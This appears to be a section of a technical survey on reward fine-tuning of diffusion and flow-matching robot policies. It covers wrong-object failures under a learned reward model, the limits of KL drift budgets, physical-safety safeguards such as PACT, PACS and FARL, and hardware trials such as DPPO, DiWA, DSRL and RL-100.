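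Another repair needs a simulator but no labels. After each attempt, the program restores the recorded scene, moves every object that isn't named in the instruction back to where it started, and re-renders the video frames. Robometer then scores the edited frames. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer in its original position, so the attempt gets a low score. The average score for wrong-object failures dropped from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61.

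Training on the edited frames raised success by 14.1 points and left wrong-object failures roughly unchanged, similar to the results with true completion. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, success rose from 19% to 82%, and none of the three trained policies stacked the decoy in testing. When the team re-rendered the frames without moving the objects back, wrong-object failures still increased on both tasks, so the improvement came from moving the objects back rather than from re-rendering.

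Re-rendering removes credit for disturbing other objects but does not penalize it. If a robot completed the task and also knocked over a glass, the edited video would show the glass upright. In the drawer experiment, the share of all attempts, successful or not, that pulled the upper drawer by more than 20 mm still rose by 4.7 ± 4.1 percentage points. Re-rendering corrects an error about which object the robot should move, but other parts of the reward must handle other unwanted effects.

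### Trials on a Franka arm

The wrong-object failures also appeared on a physical robot. Luo and colleagues built a matching full-size cabinet for a Franka Research 3 arm and ran the simulation-trained policies without further training. They tested three training runs per reward, with 40 trials each, and gave the initial policy 120 trials as well:

| Policy | Successes in 120 trials | Wrong-object failures in 120 trials |
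|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 13 (10.8%) | 10 (8.3%) |
| Trained on Robometer | 21 (17.5%) | 29 (24.2%) |
| Trained on true completion | 24 (20.0%) | 12 (10.0%) |
| Trained on re-rendered Robometer | 22 (18.3%) | 13 (10.8%) |

After Robometer training, the robot opened only the wrong drawer more often than it completed the task. Wrong-object failures were 14.2 points more frequent than after completion training (95% interval about 4 to 25 points). All three Robometer runs had more of these failures than any other run in the study. The team interleaved the trials for the first three rows in random order, so gradual hardware changes are unlikely to explain the difference. They tested the re-rendered policies later, so comparisons with those policies are slightly weaker.

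Robometer training raised success on hardware by 6.7 ± 9.2 points, a gain that could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that wrong-object failures increased than that success and failure rose together, as they did in simulation.

The check also worked on real videos. Robometer gave the initial policy's 10 wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for the 13 successes and 0.10 for all trials. These samples are small, but the gap between the failures and the overall average was large enough to predict the problem.

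### The same distance in a different direction

In simulated drawer training, the Robometer policies drifted about as far from the initial policy as policies trained on true completion did. At the end of training, path KL from the initial policy averaged 2.46 nats per decision for the Robometer policies and 2.33 for the others. The ranges across individual runs largely overlapped, at 2.23 to 2.78 and 2.11 to 2.70 respectively. A KL budget that allowed the good policies trained on true completion would therefore have allowed most of the bad Robometer policies too.

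Stopping earlier would have limited the damage, but it would also have limited the improvement. The team measured both at several points for the policy that had earlier trained on learned rewards:

| Training reward | Path KL per decision (nats) | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| Robometer | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| Robometer | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |
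| Robometer × success classifier | 0.55 | +3.2 | −0.4 |
| Robometer × success classifier | 1.20 | +8.6 | −0.7 |
| Robometer × success classifier | 2.38 | +15.5 | −0.6 |

With the better reward, a policy reached the same gain in success at little more than half the distance, without the increase in wrong-object failures. The reward determines which behaviors become more common within the amount of change that a distance limit allows.

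A limit tight enough to prevent this failure by itself would be impractical. Each attempt contains 75 decisions, so 2.46 nats per decision adds up to about 185 nats. Yet the mix of successes and failures after Robometer training diverges from the initial mix by only about 0.09 nats. To guarantee against such a change, the limit would have to be below about 0.001 nats per decision. Path KL is a poor measure of this kind of drift because most changes in a denoising path barely affect which drawer the robot opens.

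Staying close to demonstrations wouldn't necessarily help either. In the stacking task, half of the demonstrations showed the decoy being stacked, so an imitation loss would have preserved the behavior that Robometer rewarded by mistake. KL limits are still useful against very strong optimization, as in the selector run that ended with 54 wrong-object failures in 64 attempts, but they apply in the same way whether the reward is mistaken or correct.

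### Undemonstrated behavior that helps

Some departures from the pretrained policy are what people want from fine-tuning. In the bowl task, π0 often hit the dish rack or moved the wrong object, and steering with Robometer taught it to avoid both errors. The frozen π0 could already produce the corrected movements. The clearest example of new movements in a flow policy is still OGPO's larger pushes in simulated Push-T.

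Evidence of new strategies also comes from other kinds of robot policy. *VLA-RL* (2025), which fine-tunes a model that generates actions as a sequence of tokens instead of by denoising, found that simulated attempts became shorter as training progressed and interpreted this as more efficient movement. *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* (2025) also reports shorter attempts than with supervised training. Its method started from 10 demonstrations per task and reached 93% success, compared with 89% for supervised training on 100. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning may have found better strategies than those in the demonstrations. This result concerns vision-language-action models in general and isn't specific evidence about diffusion policies.

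Shorter attempts are weak evidence of a new strategy, because a policy can also save time by pausing less or missing fewer grasps. They don't always show improvement either, because if an attempt ends when a reward model classifies the task as complete, a mistake can also shorten it. Under Robometer's recipe, drawer attempts that opened the wrong drawer ended soonest on average.

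## Unsafe actions during and after fine-tuning

Physical safety needs to be measured separately from task success, because a robot arm can succeed at opening a drawer while wrenching it off its rails, or fail harmlessly by gently opening the wrong one. Most work on fine-tuning robot policies doesn't include safety measurements. *SpeedAug* (2025), which fine-tunes policies to finish tasks sooner, notes that earlier reinforcement learning on generative policies mainly aimed at higher success rates.

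### Measuring physical harm

Some measures come directly from a robot's sensors and logs: the number of collisions, the peak contact force in newtons, how close each joint comes to its position and speed limits, and how often a person has to take over. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, measures how rough the motion is. High jerk means the forces on the arm change abruptly.

Damage to objects is harder to measure, and most simulators ignore it. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, give every simulated object a health value that starts at 100. Their program splits the contact forces on an object into a part along its acceleration, $F_\parallel$, which is large in an impact, and a part across it, $F_\perp$, which is large when something squeezes the object. At each time step, the object loses

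$$d = \Lambda \max(\alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp - E,\ 0)$$

where $E$ is the load it tolerates, $\Lambda$ sets how fast it breaks beyond that load, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set its sensitivity to each kind of force. Heat and spilled liquid reduce health in a similar way. A person has to choose these numbers for each object, so the damage is only as realistic as those choices.

By this measure, a flow-matching policy cloned from unfiltered demonstrations wiped a countertop in every attempt but did so safely in only 35%. NVIDIA's GR00T, a large robot model that the team ran without further training, opened a simulated microwave door in 92% of attempts but avoided damage in only 4%. Neither policy had any reward fine-tuning from the team, so human demonstrations alone do not make a pretrained policy a safe starting point.

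### What a success reward leaves open

A reward for success alone can favor haste. If success earns a reward of 1 and the discount is 0.99 per step, success after 100 steps is worth 0.37 and success after 50 steps is worth 0.61. A policy that rushes through the task in 50 steps and succeeds 70% of the time then averages 0.42, more than a careful policy that always succeeds in 100 steps. Even without discounting, if pressing harder makes a peg slightly more likely to go in, training will increase the force.

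*ContactRL* (2025) measured the effect of such a reward on a robot that makes contact with people. With a reward only for reaching the target, contact force exceeded 50 N in 52% of runs. Adding a force term cut that to 13% without slowing the robot, and adding jerk and proximity terms reduced it to 0.2%. This is strong evidence about reward design, but it doesn't concern drift from a cloned diffusion policy.

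Evidence of roughness also comes from other kinds of policy. *SmoothVLA* (2026) measured average jerk in two versions of OpenVLA, a robot model that doesn't use diffusion. It was 0.374 m/s³ after supervised fine-tuning and 0.402 m/s³ after reinforcement learning with a sparse reward, a rise of about 7%. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning tends to exploit rapidly changing commands to earn more reward. Smoothing the commands afterward reduces the jitter but weakens the robot's response to disturbances. In *Video2Sim2Real* (2026), baselines that refined robot trajectories with reinforcement learning made unsafe or unnatural movements, and the paper concludes that preventing them would take much more reward design.

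There are fewer measurements for fine-tuned diffusion and flow policies. The main manipulation results for DPPO, DSRL, TRQAM and RoboFFT are success rates, which don't measure how hard an arm pressed. In DPPO's hardware trials, the jittery policy was the Gaussian one. The humanoid in *REFINE-DP* took 15% less time on average across three tasks after fine-tuning, which the paper attributes to more efficient actions. A shorter task time doesn't by itself show that the arm moved faster or more roughly, though faster motion would carry more energy into any collision. The most direct observation is still from Amin and colleagues, who saw overly aggressive motions when they set guidance too high but gave no force or jerk figures.

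### Harm while the robot is learning

A robot can break many objects while learning, even if the finished policy handles them gently. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) counts the failures during training that require a person to step in, such as a broken object or a ball that has rolled out of reach. Its method, FARL, uses a learned world model to predict the next few steps from the current state and the policy's proposed action, then adds up the predicted risk of failure over those steps. If the total is too high, a separate recovery policy supplies the action instead.

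In tests on a Franka arm, with three tasks and 50 training episodes per task, FARL reduced failures by 73.1% on average compared with the same kind of training without the safeguard. Preparing it took 30 to 60 minutes of teleoperation per task, some of it spent deliberately steering the robot into failures. In simulation, FARL reduced failures by 43.6%, but between 879 and 3,393 training episodes per task still contained one. FARL can protect only against failures that its world model has learned to predict. The paper doesn't describe its task policy as a diffusion policy.

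Interventions also complicate learning. If a recovery policy, a person or a filter changes the robot's action, an ordinary policy gradient wrongly attributes the resulting movement to the policy. *SafeExplorer* (2026) derives an unbiased gradient for data that mix a policy's actions with recovery actions, and its method reduced how often a simulated four-legged robot fell. According to the paper, complete safety also requires emergency stops, human supervision, hardware safeguards and formal validation.

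Fine-tuning inside a learned model avoids exploration on hardware. *DiWA* (Chandra, Nematollahi and colleagues, 2025) trains a world model on six hours of recorded robot play, then fine-tunes a diffusion policy on attempts simulated in that model, using DPPO's two layers of decisions. It adds an imitation term to keep the policy from exploiting errors in the model and then failing on the real robot. The robot can't break anything during this training, but it may still do so when it first runs the finished policy. A model trained on play with few accidents may also predict accidents poorly.

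Human supervision is the most common safeguard on hardware. In *RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tunes diffusion policies on physical robots, a person watches each attempt, marks successes and can stop the robot early for safety. Supervision doesn't guarantee safety, because an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels another 25 cm if the operator takes half a second to react.

The reward may not discourage the behavior that made the person stop the robot. On all but one RL-100 task, success earns 1, while a safety stop and a harmless timeout both earn 0. Each time step also carries a small penalty, so a dangerous attempt that ends early can score slightly higher than a harmless one that runs to the time limit. A further penalty, based on the difference between an action and the average of recent actions, does discourage jitter, which is one kind of rough motion.

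### Adding a cost to training

The simplest way to train for safety is to subtract a penalty for harm from the reward. Sheng and colleagues penalized collisions this way in their navigation reward. Balaji and colleagues subtracted simulated damage and used DSRL to steer a cloned flow-matching policy that shelves a cereal box near fragile objects. The policy completed the task safely in 33% of attempts, compared with 13% without the damage information. Most attempts were still unsafe or incomplete, perhaps because steering can only select movements that the frozen policy can generate.

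Training with a penalty weighs harm against success. If success earns 1 and breaking a glass is penalized 0.2, breaking the glass increases expected reward whenever it raises the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points. Constrained training instead maximizes reward subject to a limit on expected harm, usually by adjusting the penalty with a dual update, as LP-DS and TRQAM do for drift. Because the limit applies to an average, it still permits individual accidents, so a limit of 0.01 broken glasses per attempt allows one in every hundred attempts.

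Enforcing a constraint can also damage the skill a policy learned in pretraining. In FARL's simulated comparison, three standard constrained algorithms started from the same pretrained policy as FARL. On one pushing task, their returns were between 95 and 421, compared with 4,594 for FARL. The team suspects that the constrained objectives moved the policy away from what it had learned.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, designed a method to avoid this problem in diffusion policies. It takes a pretrained policy, the robot's own attempts and a set of cost functions $c_i$, and trains toward

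$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\, \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i c_i(s,a)\Big)$$

This is the KL-regularized optimum with negative cost in place of reward. If a violation has a cost of 1 and its weight $\lambda$ is 3, the odds of a violating action fall by a factor of about 20 but don't reach zero. PACT uses the gradient of each cost to shift the network's targets in the last few denoising steps, and it strengthens the costs gradually over several rounds. With the costs at full strength from the start, the policy lost much of its skill.

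In simulated two-armed tasks, four pretrained policies satisfied all the constraints in 32% to 41% of attempts on average. PACT raised the safe rate of the standard diffusion policy from 41% to 65% and its success rate from 45% to 73%. On four physical tasks, including carrying an egg and assembling a graphics card, safety rose by 36 points and task progress by 37. Success probably improved too because the constraints covered errors that often cause failure, such as poking an object or misaligning the gripper. The constraints didn't cover contact force, which Wu and colleagues leave to future work.

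PACT includes a proof that the expected cost doesn't rise between rounds if each round's training is exact. Its costs must be differentiable and require object positions during training. The finished policy doesn't need those positions, but perception errors during training can still affect its behavior.

### Reachability and Safe Score Matching

A robot can be certain to collide before it has touched anything. An arm moving at 1 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 cm to stop. At 8 cm from a wall, it is still clear of the wall but can't avoid hitting it unless it can turn aside. Reachability analysis identifies such states. Let $h(s)$ be positive when the robot is violating a constraint, and let $s'$ be the state after action $a$. The worst future violation under the best possible behavior satisfies

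$$Q_h(s,a) = \max\{h(s),\ V_h(s')\}, \qquad V_h(s) = \min_a Q_h(s,a)$$

If $V_h(s) \le 0$, some sequence of actions keeps the robot safe from then on. If $Q_h(s,a) \le 0$, action $a$ preserves that possibility.

*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) uses these values to train a diffusion policy with two critics: a reward critic and a safety critic that estimates $Q_h$. In states that the safety critic classifies as recoverable, the denoiser learns to follow the reward critic's gradient, but only for actions classified as safe. In other states, it learns to reduce the worst predicted violation. Diffusion suits this problem because the safe actions may form separate groups with unsafe actions between them.

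If the safety critic's error never exceeds $\varepsilon$ wherever the method consults it, then accepting only states and actions with estimates below $-\varepsilon$ guarantees that the method never accepts an unsafe one. The team says this error bound is hard to establish, and its experiments used a threshold of zero, so the method could still accept unsafe states or actions. The analysis also assumes deterministic dynamics. Even a perfect threshold would only make the training targets correct, and the trained denoiser could still produce an unsafe action.

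The tests used simulated quadrotors, an F-16 and standard benchmark robots. On HalfCheetah, the policy broke the speed limit in an average of 0.0 steps per episode, while two methods that constrain only the average cost went over their budget of 25. But violations peaked in the first 100,000 training steps, and on a physical robot they would have happened in the real world. The policy also learned without demonstrations. The results support reachability as a training signal, but they don't show whether it works for fine-tuning a cloned policy on a robot arm.

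### Filters that alter an action

A filter checks each command before the robot executes it and changes any that break a rule. Suppose a policy outputs a chunk of eight displacements, executed at ten per second. Each moves the hand 4 cm forward and 1 cm left, and at the end the gripper closes on a cup. The forward speed is 0.4 m/s, so a simple filter that caps speed along each axis at 0.25 m/s cuts each forward displacement to 2.5 cm and leaves the sideways displacement unchanged.

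The hand should end up 32 cm forward and 8 cm left, but it is only 20 cm forward. This puts it about 3 cm off the planned line, and the gripper closes 12 cm short of the cup. Every command obeyed the speed limit, but no demonstrator moved this way. If the demonstrators' hand positions when they closed the gripper had a standard deviation of 2 cm around the cup, this position is six standard deviations away. The policy must now continue from an image of a closed, empty gripper in front of a cup.

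Scaling both displacements equally would keep the hand on its line, but the gripper would still close too early. A better filter also delays the gripper command until the hand has covered the full 33 cm, which takes 1.3 seconds instead of 0.8.

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) introduces PACS, a filter based on this principle. PACS takes as input the action chunk, the robot's joint state and the measured positions of moving objects. It computes a smooth trajectory through the chunk's planned positions, keeping joint speed, acceleration and jerk within limits. It then checks, up to 1,000 times per second, whether the robot could take the next small step and still brake safely along the same path. If not, the robot carries out the last braking motion that passed the check.

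PACS guarantees that a safe stop is always available if the robot starts in a safe state and there are known limits on measurement errors, the robot's tracking errors, and how fast people and objects can move. For tasks without contact, the robot must be stationary whenever a collision is possible. For tasks with contact, its kinetic energy must stay below an injury threshold. The thresholds used were 0.265 J for a freely moving hand, 0.014 J for a hand that the robot could trap, and 0.001 J for an eye. For a moving part with an effective mass of 3 kg, these correspond to speeds of about 0.42, 0.10 and 0.03 m/s.

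The team tested cloned diffusion and flow-matching policies on a Franka arm that sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a hand and fed a printed face. They ran 30 trials per setting for each combination of policy and task. Without the PACS filter, the average success rate was 79%, but every trial broke a safety constraint. Adding the filter eliminated the violations, and the average success rate was 80%. The check counts a violation whenever the robot could hit someone with too much energy, even if no collision occurs.

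The most common alternative is a filter based on a control barrier function, whose value stays at or above zero in safe states. The filter chooses the command closest to the policy's output that keeps this value from falling too fast, which often moves the arm sideways. On the sorting task, success was 43% with this filter and 80% with PACS. In the recorded paths, the barrier filter pushed the arm into positions outside the training data, and the policy often couldn't recover from them. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) applies the same idea as PACS to driving, keeping the planned steering and changing only the acceleration.

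PACS can't solve every safety problem by slowing the arm. If a fixed obstacle blocks the path, the arm will stop and stay there. The checks also don't cover harm such as crushing an egg that the gripper already holds.

Another approach applies the constraint during denoising, so that the remaining steps can adjust the rest of the plan. *DiRecT* (2026) compares several such methods on a simulated obstacle task with 100 trials each. A plain diffusion planner completed the task in 96% of trials but was safe in only 6%. Following the gradient of a safety cost raised completion to 98% and safety to 88%, but took 6.6 seconds instead of 0.2, which is too slow for most reactive control.

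### Compliant control and fixed limits

Contact force also depends on the controller that carries out the policy's actions. Impedance control makes an arm behave like a damped spring that pulls the hand toward its target. With a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, a target 5 cm inside a table produces a steady push of 50 N, compared with 10 N at 200 N/m. At the higher stiffness, each centimeter that fine-tuning moves the target deeper into the table adds 10 N, so a small drift in actions can cause a large change in force.

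Low stiffness makes precise work harder. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026) therefore trains a policy that outputs requested stiffness settings as well as adjustments to the hand's position. Its reward includes a penalty that starts at a threshold below the force limit and grows with the square of the force above that threshold. The same low-level control could run beneath a diffusion policy, although the policy in the paper isn't one.

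Engineers can also restrict where and how the robot moves. Lei and colleagues note that two earlier systems for reinforcement learning on physical robots typically limited wrist rotation, which made training safer but ruled out tasks that need large changes in orientation. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses geometric rules as its safeguard and replays successful parts of a demonstration when the robot gets stuck. If the controller enforces such limits, they hold however far the policy drifts, but an arm can still break something inside its permitted workspace.

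### Detecting unfamiliar situations

A run-time detector raises an alarm instead of correcting the action. It can score how unusual the current image is, or sample several action chunks and measure how much they differ. Engineers usually set the alarm threshold from successful runs. If they set it at the highest score observed in 19 such runs, a new successful run from the same distribution has at most a 1 in 20 chance of causing a false alarm. This guarantee does not limit how many dangerous actions the detector will miss.

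Reward fine-tuning can make both kinds of score less reliable. A threshold set on the pretrained policy's runs may flag useful new behavior, because the fine-tuned robot visits different states. A score based on disagreement can miss failures, because fine-tuning often makes a policy's action chunks more alike. For example, a policy that consistently reaches for the wrong drawer would show little disagreement. Engineers would need to recalibrate the detector after fine-tuning and test it on the fine-tuned policy's failures.

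The safeguards differ in what they need and what they can promise:

| Safeguard | Input | Output | Guarantee and main conditions | Test setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACT | Costs, object positions in training | Retrained policy | Cost doesn't rise between rounds, if training is exact | Simulation and four physical tasks |
| Safe Score Matching | State, measure of violation | Trained policy | No false acceptances, if critic error stays within a known margin | Simulation |
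| FARL | State, proposed action | Original or recovery action | No safety guarantee; needs examples of failures | Simulation and three physical tasks |
| PACS | Action chunk, joint state, object positions | Same path at a safe speed | A safe stop is always available, if errors and object speeds are bounded | Simulation and three physical tasks |
| Compliant control | Target position, stiffness | Softer contact | Force depends on stiffness and on how far the target moves | Robotic insertion |
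| Human supervision | View of the robot | Stop or correction | None; the person must notice and react in time | Physical robots |
| Unfamiliarity detector | Observation, sampled chunks | Alarm | Limited false alarms, if new runs resemble the calibration runs | Imitation policies |

### Whether staying close makes a robot safer

The best evidence that staying close to demonstrated behavior can improve safety comes from changing the demonstrations. Balaji and colleagues trained one policy on demonstrations collected without damage information and another on a dataset with damaging episodes removed. In 20 trials of each policy on a physical arm, unsafe behavior occurred in 75% of trials with the first and 15% with the second. Imitation can therefore pass on safe behavior as well as unsafe behavior.

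Demonstrations may also leave out the hazard. All the unfiltered policies that Römer and colleagues tested broke safety constraints around people, without any drift from reward fine-tuning. In their comparison of filters, staying near the training data preserved task success, while the braking check made the policies safe. PACT made policies safer by moving them away from their pretrained behavior in a chosen direction. Luo and colleagues' drawer policies had similar path KL but very different rates of wrong-object failure.

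It is thus mostly an assumption that staying near demonstrations makes a reward-fine-tuned robot physically safer. The assumption is plausible when the demonstrations are gentle and cover the relevant hazards, and it is consistent with the aggressive motions that Amin and colleagues saw at high guidance. But none of these experiments measured force or damage while varying the limit on drift and keeping the reward fixed. Until someone runs that experiment, a KL budget is a reasonable way to protect learned skills but a poor substitute for a limit on force or speed.

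## Trials on physical robots

Most of the success rates so far come from simulation, which only approximates contact forces, camera noise and motor delays. Trials on physical robots are fewer and smaller. Some teams fine-tune in simulation and then run the policy on the robot without further training (zero-shot transfer). Others fine-tune in a learned model of the robot's surroundings or on the robot's own physical attempts.

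Where a policy is fine-tuned affects how drift can do harm. In simulation, the policy can drift toward movements that work only because of the simulator's flaws. On a physical robot, movements have to work in reality to earn a reward for success, but the robot can cause real damage while it learns.

### The furniture trials

Ren and colleagues tested DPPO on a Franka Emika Panda arm that had to attach one leg to a table. The arm had to push the tabletop into the corner of a fixture, pick up the leg, insert it and screw it in. The policy was first trained on 50 demonstrations recorded in simulation, then fine-tuned there with a reward for completing each stage. To prepare it for hardware, the team measured how much the estimated object positions fluctuated while the real robot stood still, and added the same amount of noise to those positions in simulation. They also added random noise to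 DPPO's actions to imitate an imperfect low-level controller.

On the physical robot, the policy received object positions instead of images. Four cameras tracked printed markers on the parts, and software rejected any estimate that jumped by more than 5 cm or 20 degrees. Each method had 20 trials. The experimenter arranged the parts before a policy was chosen at random, and did not know which policy was running.

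DPPO succeeded in 16 of the 20 trials. The comparison policy, which outputs a single Gaussian, had reached an 88% success rate in simulation but failed every trial on hardware, where its motion was volatile and jittery. When trained with an added cloning loss to keep it near its pretrained behavior, the Gaussian policy had a success rate of 53% in simulation and 50% on hardware.

The comparison can't show whether drift explains why the first Gaussian policy failed and DPPO succeeded, because the two also differ in policy class. A diffusion policy generates a whole chunk of actions through repeated denoising, which may make its motion smoother however far it has moved from the demonstrations. Their training apparently differed too. The action noise that DPPO tolerated reduced the Gaussian policy's success to zero, so the version that reached 88% presumably trained without it. The trials recorded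 only success or failure, not how far either policy had drifted.

Comparing the two Gaussian policies is more informative because they belong to the same policy class. If they were equally good, a gap as large as 0 versus 10 successes in 20 trials would occur less than once in 1,000 experiments. This is fairly direct evidence that keeping a policy near its pretrained behavior can help it transfer to hardware, although doing so lowered success in simulation by 35 percentage points.

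Even here, distance from the pretrained policy may not be the whole explanation. The usual cloning loss trains a policy to reproduce recorded actions. This one instead scores the new policy's own actions by their probability under the frozen pretrained policy. For a single action, it equals

$$-\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi_0(a \mid s)\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + H(\pi)$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the new policy. Minimizing the loss therefore reduces randomness as well as distance, and either effect might make the motion steadier. The team tested only one weight, 0.1, on hardware.

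DPPO's 80% success rate is also imprecise, because it comes from only 20 trials. With 16 successes, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 56% to 94%. DPPO's lead over the regularized Gaussian policy, 16 successes to 10, could be due to chance, since two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about 10% of the time.

The videos add some evidence that drift can be useful. In one failure, the pretrained policy pushed the leg down before it was lined up with the hole and then let go, so the leg toppled. The fine-tuned policy kept adjusting a misaligned leg until it went in. Ren and colleagues saw more of these corrections after fine-tuning, especially during insertion, but they didn't count them.

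### Other policies fine-tuned in simulation

Simsir and Oguz also used a Franka Panda to test LP-DS, which limits how far steering can shift a frozen policy's noise. They trained flow-matching policies on human demonstrations, learned the noise shifts in a matching simulation, and ran the steered policies on the robot without further training. In the first task, the arm had to pick up a cube from one of eight starting positions and move it to a target. With five trials per position, successes rose from 18 to 33 out of 40. In the second, the arm had to hang a mug by its handle, and successes rose from 11 to 17 out of 20.

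Success on the cube task improved in both rows of positions on the table. In one row of four positions, successes rose from 7 to 15 out of 20, with gains at every position. In the other row, they rose from 11 to 18. The remaining failures came mainly from misaligned grasps, errors in locating objects and small errors near contact. The team measured variety of behavior only in simulation, so the hardware results don't show whether the steered robot kept several ways of reaching the cube.

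Drift is harder to define for the humanoid in *REFINE-DP*. A diffusion policy plans the robot's walking velocity and hand positions, and a separate controller turns that plan into joint commands. The team fine-tuned both in simulation, using a success reward for the planner, and then ran them on a T1 humanoid. The tasks included opening and walking through a door, carrying a box, and stepping onto a platform to fetch an object. Success exceeded 90% in simulation, even in some situations outside the pretraining data. That figure does not cover the hardware runs, which show that the planner can work with object positions estimated from the robot's own camera.

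Fine-tuning also changes the controller, so the same plan can produce a different physical movement afterward. A KL divergence between the old and new planners would not measure that difference. The team recorded 50 demonstrations by teleoperation and expanded them to 1,000 with scripted planners, so 95% of the data came from scripts. A policy that stays close to this data is therefore mostly staying close to scripted behavior rather than human behavior.

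The Franka drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues gives the strongest evidence about unwanted behavior among zero-shot trials from 2026, because they counted how often the robot opened the wrong drawer over 120 trials per reward.

### Fine-tuning inside a learned world model

A learned world model predicts the results of a robot's actions, and it can replace a hand-built simulator when no accurate simulation of the workspace exists. Chandra and colleagues tested this approach on hardware with DiWA.

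They first recorded about four hours of a person operating a Franka arm around a cabinet, without assigning it particular tasks. The world model compresses each pair of camera images into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarizes the scene. The state has a memory part $h_t$, which the model computes from earlier states and actions, and a random part $z_t$. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t -\log p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big)\Big]$$

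where $x_t$ is the real observation. The first term rewards the model for reconstructing the images. The second compares two estimates of $z_t$: $q$, which uses the current images, and $p$, which has to predict without them. Once $p$ is accurate, the model can continue from its own predictions and generate imagined attempts.

The team then trained one diffusion policy for each skill on 50 demonstrations. They also trained a classifier to estimate from the latent state whether the task was complete, and used its estimate as the reward. During fine-tuning, the policy proposed a chunk of actions, the world model predicted the result, and the classifier scored it. DPPO then updated the denoising steps. Each skill took about 2 million imagined steps. At the recording's 7.5 steps per second, that many physical steps would take about 74 hours, not counting scene resets.

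Like the world model, the classifier makes errors: on simulated tasks, about 11% of the states it labeled successful were not. DiWA uses the same kind of imitation loss as the furniture trials to discourage the policy from exploiting errors in the world model. The weight of this loss was 0.05 by default, but other values between 0.025 and 0.10 worked better on three simulated tasks.

The physical robot had to open a drawer, close it and push a cabinet slider to the right. The team compared policies before and after fine-tuning, with 20 attempts per task and three training runs. Success improved substantially on all three tasks, even though the robot did not practice physically during fine-tuning. But every attempt used a fixed starting arrangement, so the trials tested reliability more than how well the policies handled new situations. The team reported success rates but did not report drift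 or contact force.

In simulation, DiWA improved performance on all eight tasks tested. DPPO needed about 2.5 million environment steps in total to match it, even though DPPO received the true task reward. Adding exact object positions to the world model's training data made fine-tuning faster and more stable, which suggests that errors in the world model limit the method.

Chandra and colleagues warn that better performance in the model doesn't guarantee better performance on the robot, so someone still has to test saved versions of the policy on the robot. Choosing the best version from these tests can exaggerate the improvement. If five versions each have a true success rate of 60% and each gets 20 trials, the highest score will average about 73%. A fresh set of trials for the chosen version would remove this bias.

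### Steering policies on the robot

Noise steering needs so little data that a robot can learn from its own attempts. In Wagenmaker and colleagues' simplest test, a Franka arm had to put a cube in a bowl, starting from a diffusion policy trained on 10 demonstrations. After about 40 attempts, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, DSRL raised success from 2 of 10 trials to 9 of 10. RLPD, a reinforcement-learning method that used the same demonstrations to learn a new policy, failed all 10 trials, and failed all 10 again when a person periodically corrected the robot during training.

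The team then steered π0, the large flow-matching policy, on another Franka arm. Success at turning on a toaster rose from 5 of 20 to 18 of 20 after 80 training attempts, and success at putting a spoon on a plate rose from 15 of 20 to 19 of 20 after 65. On a smaller WidowX arm, DSRL also improved a diffusion policy trained on more than 60,000 recordings of many tasks. The tasks tested were picking and placing an object, closing a drawer and stacking blocks, with 100 to 150 training attempts for each.

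These trials show that a robot can improve quickly without changes to the pretrained weights. They measured success, but not the noise DSRL chose or the force of the robot's movements.

Later noise-steering trials show that results depend heavily on the reward. When Thiruvenkadam and colleagues trained with Robometer, cup-stacking success fell from 45% in 20 trials before training to 5% in 20 trials after. A drop this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the training almost certainly made the policy worse.

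### RL-100's thousand successes

RL-100 has the largest set of hardware trials among these methods. Lei and colleagues trained diffusion policies for eight tasks, including folding towels and boxes, pouring, bowling and handling oranges in a juicer. The robots were a UR5 arm, a Franka arm with a multi-fingered hand, and a two-armed setup. Most tasks used a success reward with small penalties for time and jitter.

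Training has three stages. The policy first imitates demonstrations. It then improves offline in several rounds, each of which adds the robot's latest attempts to the data. Finally, it trains for a short time on fresh attempts. The table gives successes on some of the tasks, with an imitation policy that uses the same kind of 3D camera data as the baseline:

| Task | Imitation | After offline training | After online training |
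|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 32/50 | 45/50 | 50/50 |
| Pouring | 24/50 | 46/50 | 50/50 |
| Towel folding | 34/50 | 47/50 | 50/50 |
| Removing an orange from the juicer | 38/50 | 43/50 | 50/50 |
| Box folding | 24/50 | 48/50 | 50/50 |
| All eight tasks | 271/400 | 367/400 | 450/450 |

Most of the improvement came from the offline stage. The team also made a faster version of each policy that generates an action in one step. These versions succeeded in all 550 trials on seven tasks, bringing the reported total to 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials. That total covers 15 combinations of task and policy version, and the longest series for one policy was 250 towel folds.

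The offline stage has two safeguards against poor updates. PPO's clipping limits each change relative to a recent policy, and the algorithm keeps the change only if a learned model predicts an improvement of at least 5%. After each round, a new policy learns by imitation from all the data collected so far. Lei and colleagues say this step preserves skills and variety, but the new policy no longer imitates only human demonstrations. By the end of the offline stage, the data across all tasks included 804 demonstrations and 3,965 of the robot's own attempts, so demonstrations made up about 17% of the episodes.

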